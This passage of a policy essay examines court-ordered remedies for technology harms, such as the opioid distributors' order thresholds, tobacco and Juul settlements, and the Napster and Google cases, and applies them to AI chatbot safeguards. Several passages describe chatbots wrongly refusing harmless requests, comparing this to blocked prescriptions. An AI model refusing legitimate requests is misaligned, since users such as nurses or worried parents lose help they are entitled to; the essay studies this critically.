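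A monitor with access to RealPage's systems can check most of this by looking at the dates and sources of the data, which is much easier than deciding whether a recommended rent is fair. Similar wording could work for an AI company that had misused children's chats. An order could bar the company from training on those chats and require it to keep records of where its training data came from. But, like retraining, such an order would not control what the model says to children.

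Whether the data rules will lower rents is also uncertain. Landlords who all use the same model may still get similar recommendations, even if its data are a year old. RealPage's lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the company's use of nonpublic data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, while the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division promised "more real competition in local housing markets". The monitor could help settle this by comparing rents in buildings that use the software with those in similar buildings that don't, but none of the announced terms requires such a study.

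### What the better orders had in common

Meta's housing settlement changed the system's behavior fastest, and Microsoft eventually did what its protocol terms required. In both cases an outsider could test a concrete result. The companies' engineers chose how to achieve it, and the supervision lasted long enough for them to correct their first attempts. The Justice Department also had the advantage of seeing Meta's system before agreeing to the targets.

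The 2012 order against Facebook was the least effective. It required a privacy program without saying what the program had to achieve, and the assessors had little reason to look beyond the company's own description. The $5 billion penalty in 2019 shows that breaking an order can be expensive, but it came years after users' data had leaked. Better testing in 2015 would probably have protected more people than the penalty did.

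None of these orders came with good evidence that harm fell. For the housing settlement, good evidence would show that more Black families heard about suitable apartments, applied for them and moved in. Guidehouse measured ad impressions, and even the independent researchers measured only how many people saw an ad. Facebook's assessors reported on controls, not on how much data reached people who should not have had it.

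Chapman and colleagues recommend measuring parental controls by their outcomes, and the rest of an order should be measured the same way. An auditor can prove compliance by showing that a chatbot rarely gives instructions for self-harm, but researchers need a comparison to learn whether fewer teenagers hurt themselves. A company could introduce a new safeguard in different states in random order, only a few weeks apart so that nobody goes without it for long, and give teenagers in all of them the same survey. Suicides are too rare for such a short study to detect a change, but the surveys could show whether more teenagers had told an adult how they felt, or had stopped asking the chatbot for help because it kept refusing.

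## What do the drug, opioid and tobacco cases show?

Cigarette makers have been subject to court-enforced limits on their marketing since 1998, and many drug companies have signed agreements about their conduct. Government surveys and prescription databases recorded what people smoked and took during those years, so researchers can look for effects that the companies did not measure themselves.

### Cigarette advertising

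In November 1998 the largest American cigarette makers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. ABC News' *Study* (2001) reports that they agreed to pay an estimated $206 billion over 25 years, stop aiming advertisements at people under 18, and give up outdoor advertising and cartoon images such as Joe Camel.

The tobacco companies took down their billboards, since anyone could see whether one was still standing. It was much harder to tell whether a magazine advertisement targeted teenagers, because the settlement did not say how many young readers made a magazine off limits. Spending to advertise brands popular with teenagers in magazines popular with teenagers rose from $56.4 million in 1995 to $59.6 million in 2000. UChicago Medicine's *Cigarette ads target youth, violating $250 billion 1998 settlement* (2002) describes a study that found all three major companies selectively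 increased their targeting of young people after the ban. They exploited gaps between the ban and the government's definition of a youth magazine, and reached as many young readers as before.

California sued R.J. Reynolds over its magazine advertisements. In 2002 a judge found that the company had broken the settlement, partly because it had never tried to measure whether fewer teenagers were seeing the advertisements. He fined it $20 million. An appeals court upheld the finding but told him to reconsider the amount. The states could have avoided this dispute by capping the share of a magazine's readers who were under 18. A ban on chatbots "targeting" children would need a similar numerical limit.

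Teenagers smoked less after the settlement. In the federal survey of high school students, the share who had smoked in the past month fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 21.9% in 2003. The marketing limits probably explain only part of this fall. The companies raised the price of a pack by 45 cents, or roughly a fifth, as soon as they signed, and many states then raised tobacco taxes. The settlement also paid for "truth", an advertising campaign against smoking. Farrelly and colleagues (2005) compared students in places where the advertisements ran more often with students in places where they ran less often. They estimated that the campaign caused about 22% of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002, or 1.6 percentage points out of 7.3.

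Chapman and colleagues cite tobacco among the industries in which money alone did not change how companies behaved. That is fair about advertising, but the money may well have reduced smoking more than the advertising limits did. The yearly payments depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell, so they work like a tax that smokers pay. Damages for one family's loss do not work this way, because the amount does not depend on how often the chatbot fails afterward.

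### Eleven years of argument over a warning

The Justice Department sued the cigarette makers for racketeering in 1999. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public. She ordered them to publish "corrective statements" on five subjects: the health effects of smoking, addiction, "light" cigarettes, secondhand smoke, and how the companies had designed cigarettes to deliver nicotine.

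The racketeering statute lets a judge prevent future violations but not punish past ones, and the companies used this limit to contest the wording of the statements. In 2012 Kessler chose a text that opened with the fact that a court had found the companies "deliberately deceived the American public". An appeals court rejected that opening in 2015 because it concerned past misconduct. After another appeal, the statements appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017. Signs did not appear in shops until 2023.

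Chido-Amajuoyi and colleagues (2019) found in a national survey that about four in ten adults, and half of current smokers, had seen the statements. A single survey cannot show whether anyone quit because of them.

Eleven years is almost three times as long as ChatGPT has existed. The Raines' request for warnings about psychological dependency could start a similar dispute, since a company can object to each phrase as compelled speech. A judge could instead require a result, such as four out of five teenagers being able to explain the warning after seeing it, and let the company write the text.

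### Juul

Between 2021 and 2023 the e-cigarette maker Juul Labs settled with more than 40 states for over $1 billion in total. The terms varied but commonly banned cartoons, paid influencers and models under 35 from its marketing. Several also capped how much one customer could buy. Chapman and colleagues cite the Minnesota judgment, whose purchase limits were meant to stop people from buying in bulk and reselling to minors. A shop can enforce such a limit at the till without deciding what appeals to teenagers.

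Vaping among high school students fell from 27.5% in 2019 to 14.1% in early 2022, before most of these settlements, and to 7.8% in 2024. Juul stopped its American advertising and withdrew its sweet flavors in 2019, under pressure from lawsuits, regulators and the press. The federal government raised the legal age for buying tobacco to 21 that December, and the pandemic then closed schools. The settlements' terms came too late to explain most of the decline, and nobody has isolated their effect.

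Teenagers who still vaped mostly changed brands. In 2019, more than half of the high school students who vaped named Juul as their usual brand. By 2024, about 13% of young people who vaped had used Juul in the past month, while 36% had used Elf Bar, a disposable Chinese e-cigarette that Juul's settlements did not cover. The New Mexico judge feared a similar shift from Meta to its rivals.

### Drug makers that offend again

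When a drug company settles charges of fraud or illegal marketing, the inspector general of the federal health department can bar it from Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programs. Few drug companies could survive this. The inspector general usually agrees not to bar a company if it signs a corporate integrity agreement, which normally lasts five years.

The company must appoint a compliance officer, train its staff, set up a hotline, and hire an outside organization to review its practices. It must also tell the inspector general about probable violations and send a report every year. It pays a fixed sum, often $1,000 or $2,500, for each day it fails to meet a duty. A serious breach can still lead to exclusion.

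Pfizer signed such an agreement in 2004, after its Warner-Lambert unit admitted promoting the epilepsy drug Neurontin for unapproved uses. In 2009 Pfizer paid $2.3 billion to settle similar charges about the painkiller Bextra and three other drugs. Some of the alleged conduct took place while the 2004 agreement was in force. Whistleblower suits led to the settlement. Pfizer kept its access to federal programs because a subsidiary pleaded guilty in its place, and it signed a new integrity agreement.

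Exclusion is a weak threat against a company whose medicines millions of patients need. The inspector general did exclude a chain of children's dental clinics in 2014 for breaching its agreement, but other dentists could treat those children. A judge would also hesitate to shut down a popular chatbot, so an order needs smaller penalties that a court would be willing to impose.

Arnold, Stewart and Beck (2020) found that 22 of 26 large drug companies paid penalties for illegal activities between 2003 and 2016, for a total of $33 billion. This suggests that the penalties did not deter the industry, but it does not show that integrity agreements are useless, because only companies already accused of wrongdoing sign them and nobody knows how often those companies would have offended without one.

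### How an opioid limit reaches a patient

McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen deliver most of the medicines that American pharmacies sell. State and local governments sued them for shipping enormous quantities of opioid painkillers without stopping suspicious orders. In 2021, the three companies agreed to change how they handle orders for controlled drugs and to pay up to $21 billion.

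*Injunctive Relief* (2022), the part of the agreement that contains the conduct terms, requires each distributor to set thresholds for every pharmacy it supplies. A threshold is the most of a drug, or a family of drugs, that the pharmacy may buy in a given period. The process works as follows:

1. The distributor calculates the threshold with a statistical model, using the pharmacy's size, its past orders and the orders of other pharmacies in the region.
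2. The pharmacist orders drugs without knowing the threshold. The distributor may not reveal it or warn the pharmacist that the pharmacy is getting close.
3. If an order exceeds the threshold, the distributor normally blocks it and reports it as suspicious.
4. The pharmacist can ask for a higher threshold, but the distributor must first obtain a reason, review three months of data and, if necessary, visit the pharmacy.
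5. Until the distributor agrees or a new period begins, patients have to wait or find another pharmacy.

Secrecy is useful because a pharmacy that supplied dealers could otherwise keep its orders just below the limit. But if an addiction clinic opens next door to an honest pharmacy and doubles the demand for one drug, the model still calculates the limit from old orders, so the pharmacy runs out halfway through the month without warning.

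The settlement also created a clearinghouse, run by an outside vendor, to combine the distributors' data. The distributors must pay $39 million toward it over ten years. Without combined data, a dishonest pharmacy can split a large order among several distributors, none of which sees the total. Shared data could also prevent false alarms. If a pharmacy moves its business from one distributor to another, the new distributor sees a sudden jump in orders, but the clearinghouse can see that the pharmacy's total has not changed.

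A monitor checks compliance for the first five years. Each year it examines a sample of orders that exceeded a threshold but shipped anyway. It also checks whether the distributors followed the rules when pharmacies asked for higher thresholds, but only for a list of the drugs most often diverted to illegal use. None of its listed reviews measures how many patients with valid prescriptions went without medicine. Its reports go to the distributors and a committee of states, and the underlying material is confidential. By contrast, the opioid maker Mallinckrodt (2025) posts its monitor's reports on its website.

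Under the agreement, a distributor is not in breach if a computer error lets a suspicious order through, as long as it reports the error within five business days and explains how it will prevent another. This is a sensible model for a court order about a chatbot, because it gives the company a reason to disclose failures instead of hiding them. But no comparable rule requires a distributor to report and correct an order it wrongly blocked.

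The distributors' sales staff may not take part in setting thresholds, and a drop in controlled-drug shipments may not reduce their pay. These rules make sense given how many pills the companies once sold. But sales staff also hear customers' complaints, which would normally discourage a company from blocking too many orders. An AI company can likewise shield its safety team from commercial pressure, but then someone else has to represent the users whose requests it refuses.

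### Patients with valid prescriptions

The limits took effect in July 2022. In *Injunctive Relief*, a page of questions and answers, AmerisourceBergen told pharmacies to expect more flagged orders, which the company would cancel and report automatically. Within a year, distributors had canceled tens of thousands of orders, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *$21B opioid settlement is ‘disrupting patient care,’ APhA CEO says*, which summarizes an investigation by The New York Times. Pharmacists told The Japan Times (2023) that the rules also made it harder to fill prescriptions for the anxiety drug Xanax and the attention-deficit drug Adderall. Adderall was in short supply nationally at the time, so the limits were not the only cause.

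The most worrying reports concern buprenorphine, a mild opioid that relieves craving and withdrawal in people addicted to stronger ones. Such medicines cut patients' risk of death by more than half, so blocking them can cause the deaths that the settlement was meant to prevent.

In *Addressing wholesale distributor barriers to buprenorphine access*, Varisco, Thornton and colleagues (2025) held focus groups and interviews with 46 pharmacists in California, Texas and West Virginia. Distributors' limits on orders came up in every session. A West Virginia pharmacist described a store near two treatment centers that reached its limit with two weeks left in the period. Others said that exceeding the limit for one drug had stopped their orders of all opioids, although the agreement calls for separate limits. Some kept their stock for regular customers with conditions such as cancer and turned away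 people from out of town.

The same researchers asked a panel of experts for solutions. One proposal was for distributors to warn pharmacies in writing before cutting off buprenorphine. Reviewers removed it because they thought the settlement did not allow it.

These interviews show how the limits cause harm but not how many patients they affect. Hendy, Hill and colleagues (2025) surveyed 601 patients in five states for *Pharmacy Barriers to Receiving Buprenorphine Among Patients Undergoing Telemedicine Addiction Treatment*. In the previous year, 192 had gone without buprenorphine because they could not fill a prescription, 47 of them for a week or more. But only 15 patients reported that a pharmacy could not order the drug because of a limit or a backorder. Another 90 said the pharmacy had to order it first, which could reflect caution about limits or low stock. Only a third of the invited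 patients responded, and those who had trouble filling prescriptions may have been more likely to answer.

### How much of this did the settlement cause?

Pharmacists had reasons to avoid buprenorphine long before 2022. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had been fining distributors for years, including McKesson, which paid $150 million in 2017, and distributors already used thresholds. Varisco and colleagues cite 2020 research on Kentucky pharmacies that limited buprenorphine to avoid investigation. According to USC Mann School's *Despite Relaxed Prescribing Rules, Opioid Addiction Treatment Still Hard to Find*, the share of retail pharmacies carrying the drug rose from only 33% in 2017 to 39% in 2023, though it fell in five states. Pharmacies were most likely to carry it in states with the least restrictive prescription databases, including those that limit police access, so fear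 of law enforcement probably discourages pharmacies from carrying it, independently of the settlement.

The settlement seems to have made the limits more rigid. NCJA's *Patients find it hard to get drugs under opioid settlement* reports that pharmacists could previously explain a surge in demand to their distributor and still receive the drugs, but that after the settlement distributors cut them off without notice.

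National figures show no collapse in the supply of buprenorphine. Guy, Chen and colleagues found in *Buprenorphine Dispensed by Pharmacies and Administered in Emergency Departments* (2026) that pharmacies filled fewer prescriptions per person after 2021, but each prescription lasted longer. Total supply is the number of prescriptions multiplied by their average length.

| | Prescriptions per 1,000 people | Average days per prescription | Days of treatment per 1,000 people |
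|---|---|---|---|
| Urban counties, 2021 | 46.9 | 19.6 | 919 |
| Urban counties, 2025 | 42.9 | 22.6 | 970 |
| Rural counties, 2021 | 58.3 | 19.3 | 1,125 |
| Rural counties, 2025 | 51.1 | 22.2 | 1,134 |

Pharmacies supplied about 5% more days of treatment per person in urban counties and about 1% more in rural ones. The share of pharmacies that dispensed buprenorphine every month also rose between 2019 and 2025, from 65% to 72% in urban counties and from 65% to 80% in rural ones.

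The supply might have grown faster without the limits, because in December 2022 Congress removed a special registration that doctors had needed to prescribe buprenorphine. A better test would compare pharmacies that buy from the three distributors with those that buy from companies outside the settlement, before and after July 2022. No published study appears to do this. On the present evidence, the settlement made an old problem worse for some pharmacies, particularly those near treatment centers, but it did not cause most of the difficulty in getting the drug.

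Its benefits are just as hard to measure. Opioid overdoses killed 54,045 Americans in 2024, far fewer than the year before, but most such deaths involve illegally made fentanyl, which the distributors do not ship.

### Nobody accepts the blame

The distributors' trade association, HDA, points out that federal rules also require distributors to guard against diversion. The DEA replies that federal law does not require numerical limits. A letter in the California State Board of Pharmacy's papers quotes the DEA urging distributors to check that their thresholds let patients get buprenorphine "without undue delay". The states do not appear to have answered the complaints in detail. They did include a clause telling distributors to consider access to addiction medicines before adding drugs to the list of most often diverted drugs, but the clause does not apply when distributors set a pharmacy's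 threshold.

The distributors have little reason to loosen the limits on their own. Under the agreement, a distributor that complies in good faith is presumed to be acting reasonably and in the public interest under the states' laws against diversion. It could breach the agreement by shipping a suspicious order, but usually loses only a sale if it blocks a legitimate one. A chatbot company would be in the same position under an order that banned harmful outputs but didn't penalize needless refusals. The states could correct the distributors' incentives by making the monitor sample blocked orders too, and by setting a deadline of a day or two for decisions on orders of addiction medicines.

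### Prescriptions and conversations

Wrongly blocked prescriptions are easier to count than wrongly refused questions. A doctor's signature on a prescription is good evidence that the patient needs the drug. When a chatbot user asks about overdoses, reviewers have no similar evidence that the user is, for example, a worried parent. They have to judge from the conversation, and they will sometimes disagree. An order should require at least two people to review each sampled conversation independently and report how often they disagree.

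Patients also had pharmacists to speak for them. A patient who is refused once may blame the pharmacy, but pharmacists see dozens of refusals and have a professional association that can call a reporter. Chatbot users have no one in this role. A court could appoint a panel to fill it, made up of, for example, school counselors, emergency doctors and addiction specialists, and let them review samples of refused conversations and raise problems with the judge.

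In other ways an AI company could correct its mistakes more easily than a drug distributor. Its engineers can test a new classifier on stored conversations before using it on anyone, and reverse a bad change within hours. The company can also tell users when a safeguard has blocked a reply, and let them appeal, without revealing how the safeguard works. Some customers will need different limits. Staff at a poison-control center will ask a chatbot about overdoses all day, much as a pharmacy beside an addiction clinic will order more buprenorphine than other pharmacies nearby. A court order should let the company verify such customers and adjust their limits before it blocks them.

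## Can judges specify technical safeguards competently?

The opioid settlement's drafters wanted to stop suspicious orders, but the limits they set also kept medicine from some patients who had no part in the case. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, thought courts handle problems like this badly. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), he called them "polycentric" because each decision has effects at many points. He compared them to a spider web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others, and a pull twice as hard may produce a completely different pattern.

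People take part in a trial by presenting evidence and arguments, and the judge has to answer with reasons. This works for a definite question, such as whether a driver ran a red light, but works badly for dividing a collection of paintings that two museums have inherited "in equal shares". Whether one museum wants the Cézanne may depend on who gets the Renoir, so neither can sensibly argue about one painting at a time.

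Fuller's railway example is closer to AI safety. Suppose someone hurt at a railway crossing sues, and the court holds that the railway was negligent not to build an underpass there. If the line's other crossings are like it, the railway now has a reason to build underpasses at all of them. Construction accidents might then kill more people than the crossings would have with only warning signs. The construction workers were never in court. Similarly, when parents sue over a chatbot's conversations with their child, the court doesn't have before it the nurses and grieving relatives whom a stricter classifier would block.

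Fuller admitted that almost every case has some polycentric elements, and that cases differ only in degree. He thought that only management and contract were suitable for problems with too many of these elements. A performance threshold relies on management, because the company's managers decide how to reach the required result. A settlement relies on contract, although the users affected by it don't sign it. Fuller's argument is therefore strongest against judges who design the safeguards themselves.

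### Facts from a single lawsuit

Donald Horowitz, a lawyer and political scientist, made a related objection in *The Courts and Social Policy* (1977). He distinguished historical facts, about what happened between the parties, from social facts, about how people generally behave. A trial can establish what ChatGPT wrote to Adam Raine, but it is much less suited to finding out what suicidal teenagers do after a chatbot ends the conversation. The people who sue may also be unusual, and judges often don't learn how their orders affected everyone else.

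One of Horowitz's cases concerned the public schools of Washington, D.C. In 1971 a federal judge ordered the city to keep each elementary school's per-pupil spending on teachers within 5% of the average. The order was precise and easy to check, but Horowitz reported that officials met the target partly by moving specialist teachers, such as music teachers, between schools, and that equal spending did not produce equal teaching.

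### Policy without a legislature

Another objection is that settlements let attorneys general make policy that legislatures have not passed or could not pass. Zweifel-Keegan points out in *Getting to 'yes' on safe social media for teens* that Meta's settlement with the states includes several measures that courts have blocked when legislatures required them. Meta agreed to versions of Virginia's one-hour daily limit on social media for minors, which a court blocked, and a California rule on hiding like counts, which a federal appeals court struck down.

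This objection is partly right. Lawmakers normally hold public hearings, while Meta and the states negotiated in private and a judge approved the result within a day. But most attorneys general are elected, officials from both parties signed, and legislatures can still pass different rules. The main problem is that nobody in the negotiations represented users. A judge could fix much of this problem by publishing a proposed decree for 30 days of public comment before approving it, as the FTC does with its consent agreements.

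### Why courts may still be useful

Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, thought that critics had an outdated picture of a lawsuit. In *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976), he described cases about schools, prisons and other institutions in which the judge did more than decide who had won. The parties negotiated a plan, and the judge supervised it for years and adjusted it as problems appeared. On this view, a judge doesn't have to predict every effect of an order, because he can make a small change, look at the results and correct it.

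The Microsoft decree worked roughly this way, since the judge extended it when the company's documents were found inadequate. But a judge can correct only the mistakes someone reports. Under the opioid settlement, the monitor's reviews did not count patients who went without medicine, so years of supervision did not fix that problem.

Courts also have discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. Regulators can investigate too, but plaintiffs' lawyers have a strong financial reason to keep looking. Discovery could show how often a company's own tests found that a safeguard failed, and what fixes its engineers proposed. This evidence would address some of Horowitz's worries, but it would still be lopsided, because plaintiffs look for harms the safeguard missed and leave the company to present the evidence on false alarms.

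Finally, a court order should be compared with the rules that would otherwise apply, which are often whatever the company chooses. Age checks are an exception. Zweifel-Keegan reports that under New York's rules for social media, platforms may mistake for adults no more than 15% of 17-year-olds, 8% of 16-year-olds, 2% of those aged 14 or 15, and 1% of those aged 8 to 13. The rules count inconclusive checks as errors and require platforms to detect 98% of attempts to get around the checks. Meta's settlement leaves such attempts out of its error rates. A judge in an age-check case could use New York's numbers instead of inventing new ones. No similar official standard appears to exist for how a chatbot should answer a suicidal teenager.

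### LabMD: too vague to enforce

LabMD was a small company that tested patients' samples for cancer. Around 2005, someone violated company policy by installing the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer. The program exposed a 1,718-page file with the names, social security numbers and other details of 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. LabMD, which had closed by then, asked a federal appeals court to cancel the order.

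The court did so in 2018. Judge Tjoflat, in *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, imagined what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce the order:

1. The FTC tells a judge that LabMD's program lacks some measure, *x*, and is therefore not reasonable.
2. The FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable program needs *x*. LabMD's expert, who is equally qualified, disagrees.
3. Nothing in the order shows which expert is right, so the FTC cannot prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, as contempt requires.
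4. If the judge orders LabMD to add *x* anyway, he has changed the order during a hearing that was only about whether LabMD had obeyed it. The FTC can come back next year for *y*, and then for *z*.

The judge would end up running the company's security on the FTC's instructions. Juries routinely apply the word "reasonable" in negligence cases, but they judge one past event with a known result. An order has to specify in advance what will get a company punished. The requests for "reasonable safeguards" in some of the suits against OpenAI have the same defect as the FTC's order.

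Tjoflat thought a court could have enforced a narrow order, such as one requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs. Such an order would have stopped LimeWire, but not a thief with a stolen password. The FTC has since written more detailed security orders that require specific measures, such as encryption and staff training. These orders are easier to enforce, but they cover only the dangers their drafters thought of.

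### Napster: too strict to obey

Napster let its users copy music from one another's computers and kept a central index of the files. Record companies sued it for copyright infringement. In March 2001 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ordered Napster to block the songs the companies had identified, and she appointed a technical adviser to help her check compliance. Napster's first filter searched for file names, so users got around it by changing the spelling. In July the company switched off copying while it installed a new filter that recognized the sound of a recording.

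Napster reported that the new filter blocked 99.4% of infringing files. Patel told the company to stay offline until it did better. "The standard is, to get it down to zero", she said.

In *A&M Records v. Napster*, Beezer (2002), writing for the appeals court, upheld the district judge's order. He rejected Napster's complaint that she had imposed a new zero-tolerance rule, because the standard applied only to songs the record companies had listed. For those songs, Napster had to do "everything feasible". A company could meet that standard and still fail a zero-tolerance one if 0.6% of infringing files got through despite its efforts. The appeals court had suspended the shutdown while it considered the case, but Napster never restarted its free service, and it filed for bankruptcy in June 2002.

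A filter that blocks 99.4% of attempts to copy listed songs lets through 6,000 of every million. The record companies could fairly object to that number, since Napster had built its business on their music. But the only sure way to reach zero was to close the service. Judge Beezer also did not mention any limit on how many lawful files the filter could wrongly block. Demanding zero failures would be much harder to justify for a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use mostly for harmless purposes.

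### A number between "reasonable" and zero

Judge Patel could have ordered Napster to block 99.5% of attempts to copy listed songs at first and 99.9% within a year, while wrongly blocking no more than 1% of other files. Her technical adviser could have drawn samples to measure these rates. This order would have been specific enough to enforce, and a competent company might have been able to obey it.

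The judge still needs a source for the numbers. How many misses and false alarms the safeguard will produce at each setting is a technical question. A judge can't work this out, but can order the company to test its system and report the results under oath. How many harmless conversations the company may block to stop one harmful one is a question of values, on which engineers have no special authority. A legislature would be the best body to answer it, but judges often weigh competing interests, and they can do so here once they have the test results.

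Both sides will present the results in the way that suits them, so the judge needs someone who can check them.

### How courts borrow expertise

| Helper | What they do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Special master | Gathers evidence, manages technical disputes and recommends decisions | The parties can object, and the judge decides |
| Court-appointed expert | Studies a question and testifies about it | Both sides can question the expert |
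| Technical adviser | Explains the technology to the judge | May not decide facts or law |
| Monitor or auditor | Checks whether the company obeys | May not add new duties |
| Technical committee | Helps the plaintiffs and the court enforce an order | The plaintiffs and the court keep the power to enforce |

In a chatbot case, an expert would be most useful before the judge writes the order. The expert could run the safeguard at several settings on a sample of real conversations, and both sides could challenge the method. Federal judges have had clear power to appoint such experts since 1975, but they rarely use it. In a survey that the Federal Judicial Center published in 1993, only about one judge in five had ever appointed one. Many thought the power was for exceptional cases, or worried about interfering with the parties' own presentation of the evidence.

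Choosing the expert is also difficult because many people who know how to test large models work, or have worked, for the companies that build them. Judges should require candidates to disclose their past clients and investments. Letting each side reject a few candidates would also be sensible.

Monitors and technical advisers who help judges can also end up with too much power, which is partly why the New Mexico judge refused a monitor. In the Napster case, the appeals court accepted the technical adviser because the adviser had never issued findings alone.

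### A cautious judge and Google

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search, mainly by paying phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers to make it the default. In his decision on remedies, *United States of America v. Google LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), he explained that courts should approach remedies with "a healthy dose of humility". He had no expertise in search engines or in the engineering of generative AI. He wrote that a judge normally decides what happened in the past, but the parties were asking him to "gaze into a crystal ball".

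No witness at the first trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Mehta therefore applied his ban on exclusive distribution deals to Google's Gemini app as well as its search engine. He also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. These terms affect how Google distributes its chatbot and what its rivals can build, but not what Gemini writes.

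His caution led him to refuse several requests:

- **Screens asking users to choose a search engine.** Precedent told him to avoid dictating the design of products, and he saw no proof that the screens would help competition.
- **More control for publishers over how Google's AI uses their work.** He had not heard from a single publisher, and Google's dealings with them were not what had broken the law.
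- **A ban on retaliating "in any form" against rivals and partners.** It did not describe what counts as retaliation, as Rule 65(d) requires.
- **A ban on conduct "substantially similar" to what the order forbids.** An appeals court had rejected such wording when no examples came with it.

If every court followed his reason for refusing the screens, plaintiffs would be denied much of what they want from OpenAI. But that reason comes from antitrust law, where judges worry about freezing competition. When a product's design hurts people, a court may have no useful remedy except to change the design. His reason for the last refusal applies directly to chatbots, because a ban on emotional manipulation would also need examples, including examples of allowed replies.

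Mehta approved a technical committee. The federal government, the states and Google each choose one member, and those three choose two more. Together, the members must understand software engineering, information retrieval, AI, economics and behavioral science, and Mehta added data privacy and security. The committee will recommend security standards for the rivals who receive Google's data, and advise on how much data about users Google must share. Google objected that the committee would be making up terms as it went along. Mehta answered that it would only give technical help, while the plaintiffs and the court kept their authority. This division of roles is reasonable, but the court hasn't set a limit on how much user data Google must share, and the committee's advice on that limit will matter a great deal when nobody else involved understands the data.

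A 230-page opinion did not settle all the details. Mehta wrote a further opinion on the wording of the final judgment, and that opinion opens with the saying that "the devil is in the details". KGI's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026), a report from a Georgetown University institute, notes that he issued the remedies order in December 2025. In October 2026, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*, Google complained that the government was demanding measures beyond what he had intended.

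Opinions differ on whether Mehta was too cautious. ProMarket's *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (2025) praises his decision as careful and mostly well tailored to the violation. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026), Vaheesan argues that Mehta left Google with the means it had used to compete unfairly. Vaheesan's employer, the Open Markets Institute, had filed briefs supporting the government. Still, his criticism is a useful reminder that refusing a remedy also has drawbacks, because users get whatever the company prefers if a judge orders nothing out of uncertainty.

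Mehta responded by leaving the case open, which is close to what Chayes described. He did not ban Google from paying to be the default, but Swift reports that he said he was prepared to reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

The government and Google have both appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to overturn the whole verdict, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026.

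### Is a chatbot's output speech?

A judge who knows what to order may still lack the power to order it. If a chatbot's replies count as speech under the First Amendment, an order banning it from discussing a subject is a content-based government restriction on speech. Courts usually strike down such restrictions unless they are narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando refused to dismiss most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025). She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared chatbots to other media, but she wanted it to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to midwesterncitizen's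 blog post *When Chatbots Talk*.

Her ruling was narrower than some headlines suggested, because she did not decide that the chatbot's output was unprotected. According to MTSU, a university center that studies the First Amendment, she also held that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech". The company could have raised the issue again later, but the case settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

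*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory. AEI published an argument that treating AI output as something other than speech would discourage companies from developing AI tools. The critics are probably right that the First Amendment protects at least some chatbot replies. A teenager who asks about contraception has the same interest in the answer whether a person or a model wrote it. But this would not protect a company from every claim, since people can already sue over some kinds of speech, such as defamation and fraud.

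No appeals court appears to have settled the question since. *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a court refused to dismiss activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over false statements from Google's AI. To win, defamation plaintiffs must show that the output made a factual claim about someone, so they have little reason to deny that it is speech.

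The next ruling may come from a widow's suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI says it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She has asked the court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defense (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

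If chatbot output is speech, the terms most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge are bans on broad subjects, such as romance, and orders that shut minors out of a general-purpose chatbot. Florida's proposed ban on first-person language would also be hard to defend because it dictates how the chatbot expresses itself. Time limits and requirements to hide like counts are vulnerable too, although the New Mexico judge ordered both. Required warnings are safer if they are factual and undisputed, but a warning about psychological dependency may not meet that standard.

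Orders to delete data, keep records or test a model are much less open to First Amendment challenges, because they don't restrict what anyone can read. Age checks for sexual material are also fairly safe, since in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites.

Settlements avoid much of this problem because a company can waive its own objections, though not its users' rights. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not pressure private companies into suppressing other people's speech on the government's behalf. A user who lost access to lawful information could try to challenge a settlement under that decision, though a court-approved agreement is easier to defend than a threat made in private.

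### Which terms can a judge set well?

| Kind of term | Can a judge set it well? | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Output ban | Yes for narrow, clearly harmful content; no for broad subjects | Examples, and an allowance for rare failures |
| Required feature or default | Usually | A way to test it, and a date to review its effects |
| Performance threshold | Yes, with expert help | Measured starting rates, and limits on both misses and false alarms |
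| Process duty | Yes, if it names the tests and what follows from a bad result | An auditor who can see the data |
| Deletion | Yes for data; rarely for a whole large model | Records of where the data went |
| Ban on access or development | Rarely | Strong evidence that no milder term would work |

Judges do best with terms they could check themselves with a test account, such as a default setting or a deadline for reviewing reports. If such a feature turns out to be a mistake, engineers can usually reverse it quickly. Judges do worst when they have to predict how millions of people will react, as with a ban on minors using ChatGPT, because a trial provides little evidence about where the minors would go instead.

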